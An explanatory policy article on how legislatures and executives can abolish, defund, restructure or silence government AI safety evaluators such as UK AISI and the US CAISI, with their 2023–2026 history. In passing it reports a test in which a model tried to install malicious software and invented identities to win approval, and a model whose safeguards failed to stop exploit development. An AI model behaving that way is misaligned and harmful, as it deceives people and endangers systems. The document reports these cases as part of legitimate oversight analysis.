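# Can Legislatures Abolish, Reorganise or Defund Independent AI Safety Evaluators, and What Happens to Oversight?

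## What is an independent AI safety evaluator, and who controls it?

An AI safety evaluator tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and reports the results, but does not develop those systems itself. The two best-known evaluators belong to governments. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also began as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden, and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Private firms do similar work.

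Without independent evaluators, developers assess the safety of their own models. A committee of the British House of Commons heard in 2026 that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Evaluators are one part of oversight, which means that someone able to find problems and make them known checks AI developers or a government.

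ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reported that in October 2026 UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, ahead of its wider release. Such a test starts when the developer gives the evaluator access to the model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often give the American centre a version with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The testers set the model tasks, from security puzzles to jobs that require long chains of reasoning, and report their findings to the developer, who can repair the safeguards before release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a test of Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, in which the model tried to install malicious software and invented identities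 to win people's approval, though nobody had told it to. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour, but they could not forbid Anthropic to release the model, because UK AISI does not approve or ban models.

### Kinds of evaluator

UK AISI and CAISI are both units inside a ministry. UK AISI is in the technology secretary's department, and CAISI is in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, which is part of the Commerce Department. A minister can set up such units quickly, without waiting for a law, which is presumably why governments started with them.

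A regulator, by contrast, can compel developers to act. The Commons committee wants one for Britain, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit deployment. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in November 2026, would give a comparable role to the National Security Agency. Developers would have to submit powerful models before release, and deployment would generally depend on their carrying out the agency's recommendations. But MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that if the government does not finish its review within 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer may go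 ahead. Under such a rule, cutting the reviewers' staff would weaken the review requirement even if the law stayed the same.

Some watchdogs work for the legislature. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the supreme audit institution of the United States, reports to Congress and not to the president. It audits government and does not test AI models for danger. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft bill, from June 2026, would add to the GAO's government audits by having it examine how federal agencies adopt AI and which statutes burden AI innovation.

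Private auditors are funded by developers or donors. Their output can be as detailed as any government's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that when the security firm tested OpenAI's model on attacks against real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 14%, 15% and 17%, and neither model solved a challenge in the top category. But the leading developers can limit such firms' access and do without their evaluations, as Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* noted in November 2026. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, adds that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A legislature has less control over a firm it does not fund, at least until it starts to license auditors, as it would under the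 Great American AI Act.

### Five things that an evaluator needs

Every kind of evaluator needs a legal existence, money, staff, access to models and the freedom to publish. Different people can withdraw each of these, and losing just one can stop an evaluator from doing its job.

**Legal existence.** The executive branch created CAISI, and as FedScoop notes, Congress has never formally authorised it. Its parent, NIST, has a firmer legal basis because it works under statutory mandates. When a minister sets up a body by decision, a successor can rename, merge or close it the same way. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the centre in June 2025 without any act of Congress. UK AISI is in much the same position. The British government once promised to put it on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation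 and Technology Committee report*, but in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* still described it as having no statutory power.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that writing CAISI into law would keep a hostile administration from easily sweeping it away. That seems right, but a statute protects a body mainly from the executive, because the legislature can still amend or repeal it. Regulators and the GAO, which exist by statute, are already in that position. A private auditor needs only ordinary company law, plus a licence where the law requires one.

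US budget procedure separates authorisation from appropriation. An authorisation is a law that creates a body or programme and may set a ceiling on its funding, but it provides no money. An appropriation is a law that provides money, usually for one year. CAISI has had appropriations without an authorisation, which is legal but leaves it with little to cite in support of its funding when the next budget is decided.

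CAISI's figures show how much authorised and appropriated funding can differ. For fiscal 2026 Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million, which sets a maximum but no minimum. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient, proposed $100 million and then withdrew the proposal. Even if the bill had become law with either amount, the centre would have received none of that money until Congress appropriated it.

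The actual money for fiscal 2027 depends on other committees. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million, and told NIST to use part of it for a new grant programme for the security of AI chips. It also proposed cutting NIST's total budget by $547 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft on 12 November, six weeks into fiscal 2027. Meanwhile, CAISI has topped up its budget with a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology.

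Spending laws can also carry riders, which are conditions that forbid or require a particular use of the money, and these sometimes help a watchdog. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reports that the fiscal 2026 package barred agencies from shifting funds to eliminate programmes or relocate offices without congressional approval. This protects against action by the executive, and it comes up for renewal along with the funding.

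In Britain, Parliament votes money to UK AISI's parent department, and ministers decide how much of it the institute gets. A private auditor can lose its income when a client or donor withdraws.

**Staff.** Whoever appoints the head of a government unit can usually remove that person. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's newly chosen director after four days. Some regulators' leaders have for-cause protection, which means they can be dismissed only for stated reasons such as misconduct, but CAISI has no statute that could contain such a rule. Legislatures can also restrict staffing, sometimes unintentionally. The House science committee's bill is meant to strengthen the centre, but it caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it.

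Developers currently have the decisive say over evaluators' access to models, not ministers or legislatures. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, all under voluntary agreements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

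UK AISI, too, depends on goodwill, and it also depends on a foreign government. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them, and UK AISI acknowledged that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but would not call the arrangement permanent. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about that. The Commons committee wants statutory powers of access. These would bind companies that do business in Britain, but it is less clear whether they would prevail against a contrary request from Washington.

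**Freedom to publish.** A government unit needs its superiors' permission to publish. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The centre's web page still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in late November. A private auditor's contract with the developer may determine in advance whether it can publish. An evaluator that cannot publish may keep its name, budget, staff and access to models, but nobody outside government can learn what it found. That comes close to nullification, a change that leaves an oversight body or its name in place, or replaces it, but ends its ability to check anyone.

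### Independent of whom?

The Associated Press called CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department" in an article that also said CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. CAISI, however, is part of NIST, which is part of Commerce. It has no statute and no permanent leader, and the head of NIST is also its acting director. The AP most likely meant that CAISI is independent of the AI companies, which is a reasonable description.

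Formal independence from government is the protection a body has on paper, such as fixed terms for its leaders or a guaranteed budget. Actual independence is how free the body is in practice to choose its work and publish its findings. CAISI has almost no formal independence, and its actual independence shrank during 2026.

UK AISI has about as little formal protection as CAISI. Yet Transformer found in July 2026 that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about their newest models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This is partly because UK AISI is larger, with more than three times CAISI's staff and roughly six to eight times its money, depending on whether one counts CAISI's loan. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives the institute influence but does not make it independent. It could do badly under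 a prime minister who does not like it.

An evaluator also needs influence, because even an independent one can't act as a check if everyone ignores it, and nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Some people quoted by the Associated Press defended CAISI's new link to the White House because it could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, and both sides could turn out to be right.

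CAISI's official tasks also give it competing aims. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to lead evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, serve as industry's main point of contact in government, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its scientists may test as honestly as anyone, but their employer has a stake in the results for American models.

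In the United States, most of the interference with the government's AI evaluation centre so far has come from the executive, which changed the centre's name, removed its director and stopped its reports. Congress has kept the centre small and has not established it in statute, but rejected the cuts the White House sought for NIST in fiscal 2026.

No case has come to light of a legislature abolishing an AI evaluator by law, in the United States or elsewhere, though one may exist. The bills now before Congress mostly move in the opposite direction. In late November 2026, House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill establishing CAISI by law, with $100 million a year until 2029, before the new Congress sits on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and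 colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety and a rival bill with wider incident reporting and new audit requirements.

The lack of a law abolishing CAISI is only mildly reassuring, because CAISI has no statute for Congress to repeal, and annual funding runs out unless Congress renews it.

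## How can a legislature weaken an evaluator?

When a legislature passes nothing, most existing laws stay in force, but annual budgets and laws with an end date expire. *The Political Economy of Law* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, writing as McNollgast, 2005) calls the outcome when no new law passes the "reversionary policy". An evaluator with its own statute then continues to exist, but its budget usually falls to zero. Opponents may therefore be able to defund it just by blocking its budget, without winning the votes needed to abolish it.

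How hard it is to win those votes depends on the country. A new American law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of both chambers can override the veto. Committees and party leaders can also block a bill. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faces only a relatively weak upper chamber.

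### Abolishing, moving or restaffing the body

A legislature can abolish an evaluator by repealing its founding statute. The staff lose their authority to act on the date the repeal takes effect. CAISI and UK AISI have no founding statute, so Congress or Parliament would instead have to forbid the parent department from running such a body.

Government agencies end more often than people tend to think. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, cites his earlier finding that close to 60% of the US agencies created since 1946 no longer existed. An older count by Herbert Kaufman found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but it left out agencies that began and ended between its two reference years, 1923 and 1973.

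A merger or transfer moves the evaluator's tasks into a larger body, as when Congress merged the US arms control agency into the State Department in 1999. The head of the larger body then sets the priorities. Testing may also lose its own budget line, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice if its funding shrinks.

A legislature can also keep an evaluator in place but rewrite its mandate. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House hearing that CAISI should focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By July he was also stressing the need to recruit people who could test models. A statute that followed only his January remarks could make the centre permanent but leave testing out of its mandate.

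A legislature can also use reorganisation to remove an official whom the law protects from dismissal. If it abolishes the office and creates a nearly identical one, the official's fixed term ends with the old office and someone else can fill the new post. The legislature can then say that it dismissed nobody. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner this way at the start of 2012.

Changing who appoints the members usually works more slowly, because sitting members serve out their terms. Adding seats is quicker. If scientific academies choose all five members of a board and a new law adds six seats for a minister to fill, the academies' members become a minority once the minister fills the new seats.

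### Letting seats or laws lapse

Many boards need a quorum, a minimum number of members, before they can decide anything. If a five-member board needs three and has only two, its staff can keep working but the board can't approve a report. The US Senate confirms many such appointments, so its majority can keep seats empty without passing a law, and sometimes a single committee chair can do the same by not scheduling a hearing.

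Presidents have tried to avoid Senate confirmation by making appointments while the Senate was in recess. MacDonald (2013), in *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, describes how Senate Democrats stayed in session to stop George W. Bush from doing this, which limited what several independent agencies could decide. An evaluator with a single head and no voting board, like CAISI, does not need a quorum to make decisions, though it can still spend a long time under an acting director.

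A sunset clause ends a law or a body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Opponents can block the renewal or use the deadline to bargain. As McNollgast point out, whoever controls the agenda gains more power from a take-it-or-leave-it offer when the alternative is no body at all. Supporters might then accept an evaluator without access to unreleased models rather than have no evaluator. Some scholars still recommend sunset clauses because they concentrate political intervention in a public review at a known time, instead of in private day-to-day requests.

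### Cutting off money or attaching conditions to it

Congress can set the terms of an appropriation or deny it outright (Stiff, 2020, *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*). An evaluator denied funding still exists in law, but it can't pay anyone. It also can't simply charge developers for tests and keep the fees, because federal agencies must generally hand the money they receive to the Treasury unless another law lets them keep it.

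Defunding is often easier than repeal because the evaluator's budget is a small item in a bill that funds whole departments. A president who wants to save an evaluator with a $10 million budget may have to veto billions of dollars in other spending. Few legislators are likely to look closely at so small a sum, and nobody has to propose abolishing the evaluator. Ryan and Minkoff cite a 1998 spending bill with 27 separate policy provisions, on subjects from children's online privacy to fisheries. The law professor Neal Devins argued in 1987 that the appropriations process prevents Congress from considering policy fully.

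Failing to pass a spending bill is a poor way to defund one evaluator, though, because the rest of its department loses its money too. Congress usually avoids this with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally carries on the previous year's funding. One was keeping the government open in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. Some departments, not including Commerce, then went through a partial shutdown until the House passed a spending package by 217 votes to 214, as Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) reports. Deadlock is therefore more likely to freeze an evaluator's budget than to end it. To defund only the evaluator, opponents need to pass a spending bill that leaves out its money.

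The same process can protect an agency. In the fiscal 2026 bills, appropriators rejected a 57% cut the White House requested for the National Science Foundation.

A rider in a spending bill can stop part of an evaluator's work without changing its budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (2016), a rider that limits spending must take the form of a prohibition and must not impose new duties on officials. A hypothetical rider might read, "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to publish evaluations of unreleased AI models." Congress can often also change policy more directly in a spending bill because, as MacDonald notes, House and Senate majorities routinely ignore their own rules against it.

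Riders of this kind apply for one fiscal year, but Congress can renew them. MacDonald traced 105 riders that blocked regulations between 1989 and 2009. They lasted 4.88 years on average, with a median of two years, so most were short-lived and a few lasted decades. Once one party controlled both Congress and the White House, Congress was more likely to drop riders from a period of divided government, presumably because the majority could then rely on a friendly president.

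Independence from the president had the opposite effect. Riders against independent regulatory commissions were 83% to 89% less likely to disappear in a given year than riders against other agencies, depending on the statistical model. MacDonald had expected this because even a sympathetic president can't easily change what a commission does. Riders against an evaluator may therefore last longer if it is independent of the president.

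### Limiting access, publication and state evaluators

A legislature can weaken an evaluator without cutting its funding by restricting what it tests and publishes. A law could confine testing to models already on sale, require the developer's consent before publication, or require every report to go to a minister first. Restrictions on access can do lasting damage even if a later legislature lifts them, because the evaluator can't go back and test a model before its release.

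A national legislature can also weaken state or provincial evaluators by overriding the laws they rely on, which American lawyers call pre-emption. Congress generally can't close a state's agency, but with a single law it could stop all 50 states from requiring developers to give state agencies access or information. A state could keep paying its testers, but they would depend on developers' voluntary cooperation.

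### The instruments compared

The table gives rough judgements for an evaluator with its own US statute. "New law" means a bill that both chambers pass and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto.

| Instrument | Speed | Visibility | Votes needed | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Slow to pass, then quick | High | New law | Hard: another new law and a new staff |
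| Merger or transfer | Months or years | Medium | New law, unless a statute lets the executive do it | Hard once staff have moved |
| Ending terms by reorganisation | Quick after passage | High | New law | Hard: the replacement has a term too |
| Changing who appoints | Gradual, or quick with added seats | Medium | New law | Hard: another new law, and members may serve out terms |
| Leaving seats unfilled | Gradual, as terms end | Low | None: the Senate need only not act | Easy: confirm new members |
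| Zero appropriation | Quick once the money runs out | Medium | A spending bill without the money, or none if all funding lapses | Easy in law, hard if staff have left |
| Frozen appropriation | Gradual | Very low | No extra vote beyond the usual funding law | Easy in law, slower in practice |
| Rider | Quick | Low | Passage of the spending bill | Easy: it normally ends with the fiscal year |
| Sunset clause | On the set date | Low until then | None at expiry | Easy before the date, new law afterwards |
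| Limits on access or publication | Quick | Low to medium | New law or a rider | Mixed: missed tests stay missed |
| Pre-emption of state evaluators | Quick after passage | High | New law | Hard: another federal law |

In Britain, a government with a secure majority could use most of these methods with little difficulty, so defunding has less advantage over repeal there.

### Why a modest cut can halve the work

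An invented example shows how a budget cut affects testing. Suppose an evaluator has an annual budget B of $20 million. It spends F, $8 million, on fixed costs such as secure computers and core staff, and c, $1 million, on each evaluation. The number of evaluations it can complete is

(B − F) / c = (20 − 8) / 1 = 12.

A 30% cut reduces B to $14 million. The fixed costs stay the same, so the evaluator completes (14 − 8) / 1 = 6 evaluations, half as many as before. If developers release 15 major models a year, coverage falls from 80% to 40%.

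The percentage loss of output equals the percentage cut multiplied by B / (B − F), where B is the budget before the cut and F is fixed costs. For this evaluator, with a budget of $20 million and fixed costs of $8 million, the multiplier is 20/12. The same percentage cut reduces output more when fixed costs are a larger share of the budget. After a 60% cut, this evaluator would still spend $8 million a year, all of it on fixed costs, and test nothing.

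A frozen budget can have the same effect when the workload grows, and legislators could still truthfully say that they had never cut it. Suppose B stays at $20 million, but after two years there are 24 major releases a year and each evaluation costs $1.5 million, because newer models need longer tests. The evaluator then completes 8 evaluations and covers a third of the releases. It would need $36.8 million to get back to 80%.

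CAISI's budget has followed this pattern. It was $10 million for fiscal 2026, unchanged from the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that government struggles to recruit testers who could earn more in the private sector.

The formula leaves out the evaluator's option to spend less on each evaluation. After the 30% cut, the hypothetical evaluator could still publish 12 evaluations if it spent $500,000 on each instead of $1 million. The tests would be shallower, so judging whether a cut has done harm requires looking at their depth as well as their number.

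Restoring an evaluator's budget may not quickly restore its work. *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar 2025) distinguishes the power to direct an agency from the agency's capacity, which depends on a well-managed team with expertise and experience. The paper is about the presidency, but the distinction matters for Congress too, because a single vote can restore an appropriation without bringing back the people who left.

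### Why legislators build weak or strong evaluators

Legislators can also make an evaluator weak from the start. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in a 1989 chapter that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective". According to Wikisum's summary, *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, interest groups that fail to stop a new agency still bargain over its design. They ask for appeals, delays and appointment rules that let politicians interfere. The agency's supporters agree to some of this because they need the votes.

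The supporters also limit what the agency can do. They may lose the next election, so they write detailed mandates and rigid procedures to stop their successors from redirecting it. A law that listed the exact tests an AI evaluator must run would protect it from a hostile minister, but the list could be out of date within a year.

Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), points out that the American system makes laws hard to pass and easy to block, so a weaker coalition than the one that created an agency can defend it. That helps protect an evaluator established by statute from repeal, but it doesn't help much with annual funding, which requires new legislation each year that the agency's opponents can block.

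McNollgast put more weight on legislators' wish to control agencies without watching them all the time. Procedures can provide much of this control, and so can the size of an agency's staff compared with its tasks. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to contract out the writing of its safety rules, usually with a budget well below the cost of preparing them. Only groups willing to pay the difference took part, mainly testing organisations backed by manufacturers or consumer groups. An evaluator with too little money to design its own tests could similarly come to depend on developers' tests.

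The burden of proof matters even more in McNollgast's account. An American drug company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. For new chemicals, a 1976 law required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that they were hazardous before it could regulate them. McNollgast report that the agency had regulated none of 50,000 chemicals under those provisions. The proposed AI Security Act starts closer to the drug model, with review before release. Once its deadline passes, the developer may go ahead, which moves the Act towards the chemicals model.

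Procedures don't always have the effects this theory predicts. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. During the public comment process, the agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to benefit.

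Moe and McNollgast explain protective structures as a defence against future majorities, but Lewis points out that a future majority can change the law that contains them. Changes of party control greatly increased the rate at which US agencies ended. Yet among agencies created between 1946 and 1997, those protected from the president lasted longer than the rest. Lewis argues that this is because limiting the president's influence keeps an agency's policies closer to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to end it.

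That explanation is only partly reassuring for AI evaluators. An honest evaluator can't change its test results to keep Congress content, the way a regulator can adjust its policy. Protection from the president would probably help an evaluator while Congress wanted to know about dangerous models, but help much less once the evaluator's findings embarrassed the majority in Congress as well as the president.

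## What has happened to government AI evaluators since 2023?

Congress has used few of these instruments on CAISI, the American evaluator. Apart from its flat budget, almost everything that happened to it between 2023 and 2026, from its founding to its latest name, came from the president, White House staff or the Commerce Department.

### Founding, departures and a first new name

The US AI Safety Institute began work inside NIST in November 2023, under President Biden's executive order on AI. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its original jobs were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium on responsible AI development. Congress did not vote to create the institute, but gave it $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart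 published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

President Trump revoked Biden's order within a week of returning to office in January 2025. This could have ended the institute, which no statute required, but the Commerce Department kept it running. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Axios reported that month that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 employees on probation, the early period of a federal job when dismissal is easiest. The institute was little more than a year old, so it was bound to have many such employees. It is unclear how many of them it lost, but the pressure came from the executive branch, not from a cut by Congress.

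On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and announced that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which limits he meant, because the institute's agreements with developers were voluntary and it had never had the power to limit anyone. In its new list of tasks, the department put more weight on American competitiveness and on foreign AI systems, which CAISI was to search for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour.

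The centre's work seems to have changed less than its name. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier (the most capable) models, as it had since the Biden years. It also kept publishing its work for another year, including evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

### The director, the web page and the reports

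In April 2026 the White House intervened more directly, removing Collin Burns, CAISI's new director, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. Earlier that year, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

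Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July, so a past job with a developer can't have been a general bar. A government could still reasonably worry about a chief tester who had recently worked for one of the companies under test.

In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The deletion does not cancel the agreements, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check which developers have promised access to their models, and publicity is one of the few things that can hold a developer to a voluntary promise.

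On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. For CAISI, the division of responsibilities mattered more than the length of access. According to a letter from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the order has the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberspace. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments.

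CAISI is not on that list, although it had been testing models for dangerous cyber capabilities for some time. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 June that administration officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government. Gizmodo's summary of the story names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the instruction. In the remarks Gizmodo quotes, a White House spokeswoman neither denied the story nor explained the decision, and said that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

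The centre's findings also seemed to have little influence inside government. That summer the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested one of them only days before it went offline, and the centre's new head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Yet Transformer found that the decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and former AI czar David Sacks. CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, even though CAISI is part of the department that formally made it.

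Fall left in July, about three months after taking over, but sources differ on whether Fall resigned or was ousted. The Associated Press reported a resignation. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, gave both accounts in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He first wrote that Fall resigned, then, in a list of questions, cited public reporting that the White House had abruptly ousted both Burns and Fall.

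The evidence favours resignation over dismissal. Khanna supported that list of questions with the Journal's story, which came out on 9 June, before Fall left, and Transformer's article, which still describes Fall as the head of CAISI. Neither could have reported that the White House dismissed him. Fall could have resigned under pressure, having just spent the summer watching others decide matters that the centre had tested, but no source here shows that anyone pushed him to leave.

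Since then Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been CAISI's acting director. The Senate confirmed him as NIST director in May 2026. Congress had no vote on Burns or Fall, because CAISI's director does not need confirmation.

### Were the reports too dangerous to publish?

There is a serious argument for the publication halt. According to the Journal, officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Anthropic shared the worry enough that it at first gave Mythos only to a limited group of organizations that would look for security holes. An attacker could learn from a detailed report on such a model which safeguards fail and which kinds of attack the model is good at. There is also a more technical reason to keep some tests secret. If developers know the exact tasks in a benchmark, they can train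 a model to do well on them, and the result is then a poor measure of the model's other abilities.

These are good reasons to withhold exploit code, test questions and perhaps whole sections of a report, but weaker reasons to keep a test's existence or broad result secret. A government can announce that a model failed a biological weapons test without publishing instructions for making a weapon.

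CAISI's publications after June fit the security explanation badly. In July NIST posted a joint preliminary assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The testers reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The government released this finding about cyberattacks, on a model whose weights anyone can download, a month after telling CAISI to stop. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was still on its web page in November.

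So the halt was not total. Two cases are too few to prove a rule, and officials may have cleared these reports individually because they contained nothing an attacker could use. But a policy of protecting American companies from bad publicity would have produced the same two exceptions.

Khanna complained about a different omission, citing reporting that CAISI had dropped censorship and Communist Party talking points from its latest evaluations of Chinese models. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration itself had told the centre to study Chinese models for both and to publish the results "as appropriate". Security is an unlikely reason for the omission, because knowing which topics a chatbot avoids doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A staff shortage is a more innocent explanation, given that the centre had just lost its second director in three months.

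Rivalry inside the administration may explain more than either secrecy or deference to industry does. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal described the June order as a victory for Bessent and Cairncross. The order put Bessent's department in charge of part of the new classified process, and Cairncross helped silence the centre that was already doing similar work in public. These explanations are compatible, because an official can sincerely believe that a report is dangerous and also be glad that a competing office can't publish it.

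### Two letters from Congress

Budd addressed the letter, dated 26 June, to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Budd praised the administration's wish to secure critical infrastructure and called the NSA's expertise world-class, then asked the administration to have the NSA and CAISI work together and to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The argument was mainly about competition. Budd wrote that American researchers and developers learn from open findings, and that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

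Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna asked for the specific reasons why the two directors were removed, the web page was deleted and publication was halted, and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Khanna set a deadline of 1 September.

Both men based their case on the threat from China rather than on the public's need to know about American models. Perhaps they judged that no other argument would persuade this administration. But even if the administration granted everything they emphasised, CAISI could publish freely on DeepSeek and Moonshot and publish nothing about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

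A letter from a member of Congress is not binding. More than two months after Khanna's deadline, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about it. Congress has passed no law on the matter. The fiscal 2026 spending package told NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk, but CAISI can follow that instruction without publishing any results.

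### A second new name and a line to the White House

In September 2026 Trump signed a directive telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI soon afterwards, presumably because of the directive. The new name reads oddly to specialists, who use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. The 2025 renaming came with a new account of the centre's purpose, but this one does not seem to have.

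Two former government officials told the Associated Press about the centre's informal reporting to the White House, speaking anonymously to protect people still working there. The AP's article of 8 November did not say which White House office receives the reports or what the reporting involves. From the published account, it could be ordinary coordination, such as a weekly telephone call about test results, or it could involve clearing each finding with a political adviser.

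The events of the summer support those who welcome the arrangement, because CAISI had tested Mythos and nobody with power paid much attention. If its staff now speak directly to decision-makers, their results could matter more, and the office has a better chance of getting money if the president's advisers find it useful. Britain offers some support for this view, because UK AISI is close to the prime minister and also shares its findings with other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

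But the British institute publishes results as well as being close to government, whereas CAISI gained its channel to the White House five months after officials had stopped most of its reports. Outsiders can compare a published finding with what the government then does, but not a finding that goes only to the White House. A tester who disagrees with an adviser's summary of the work also has no public version to point to. The arrangement would look much better if the reports resumed.

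Congress's limits on reorganisations in the fiscal 2026 package did not help here. They also bar agencies from cutting more than 5% of a programme's staff or funding without approval, but an informal reporting line does not move any offices, employees or money. As MeriTalk describes them, the restrictions would not have stopped the White House from dismissing a director or the Commerce Department from deleting a page, and they did not prevent the publication halt.

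The voluntary safety pact that Trump asked AI companies to join in September could give CAISI more to do. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises, and CAISI would be an obvious choice for the job. But when the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House pointed instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a council of scientific advisers that is to write a report on risks.

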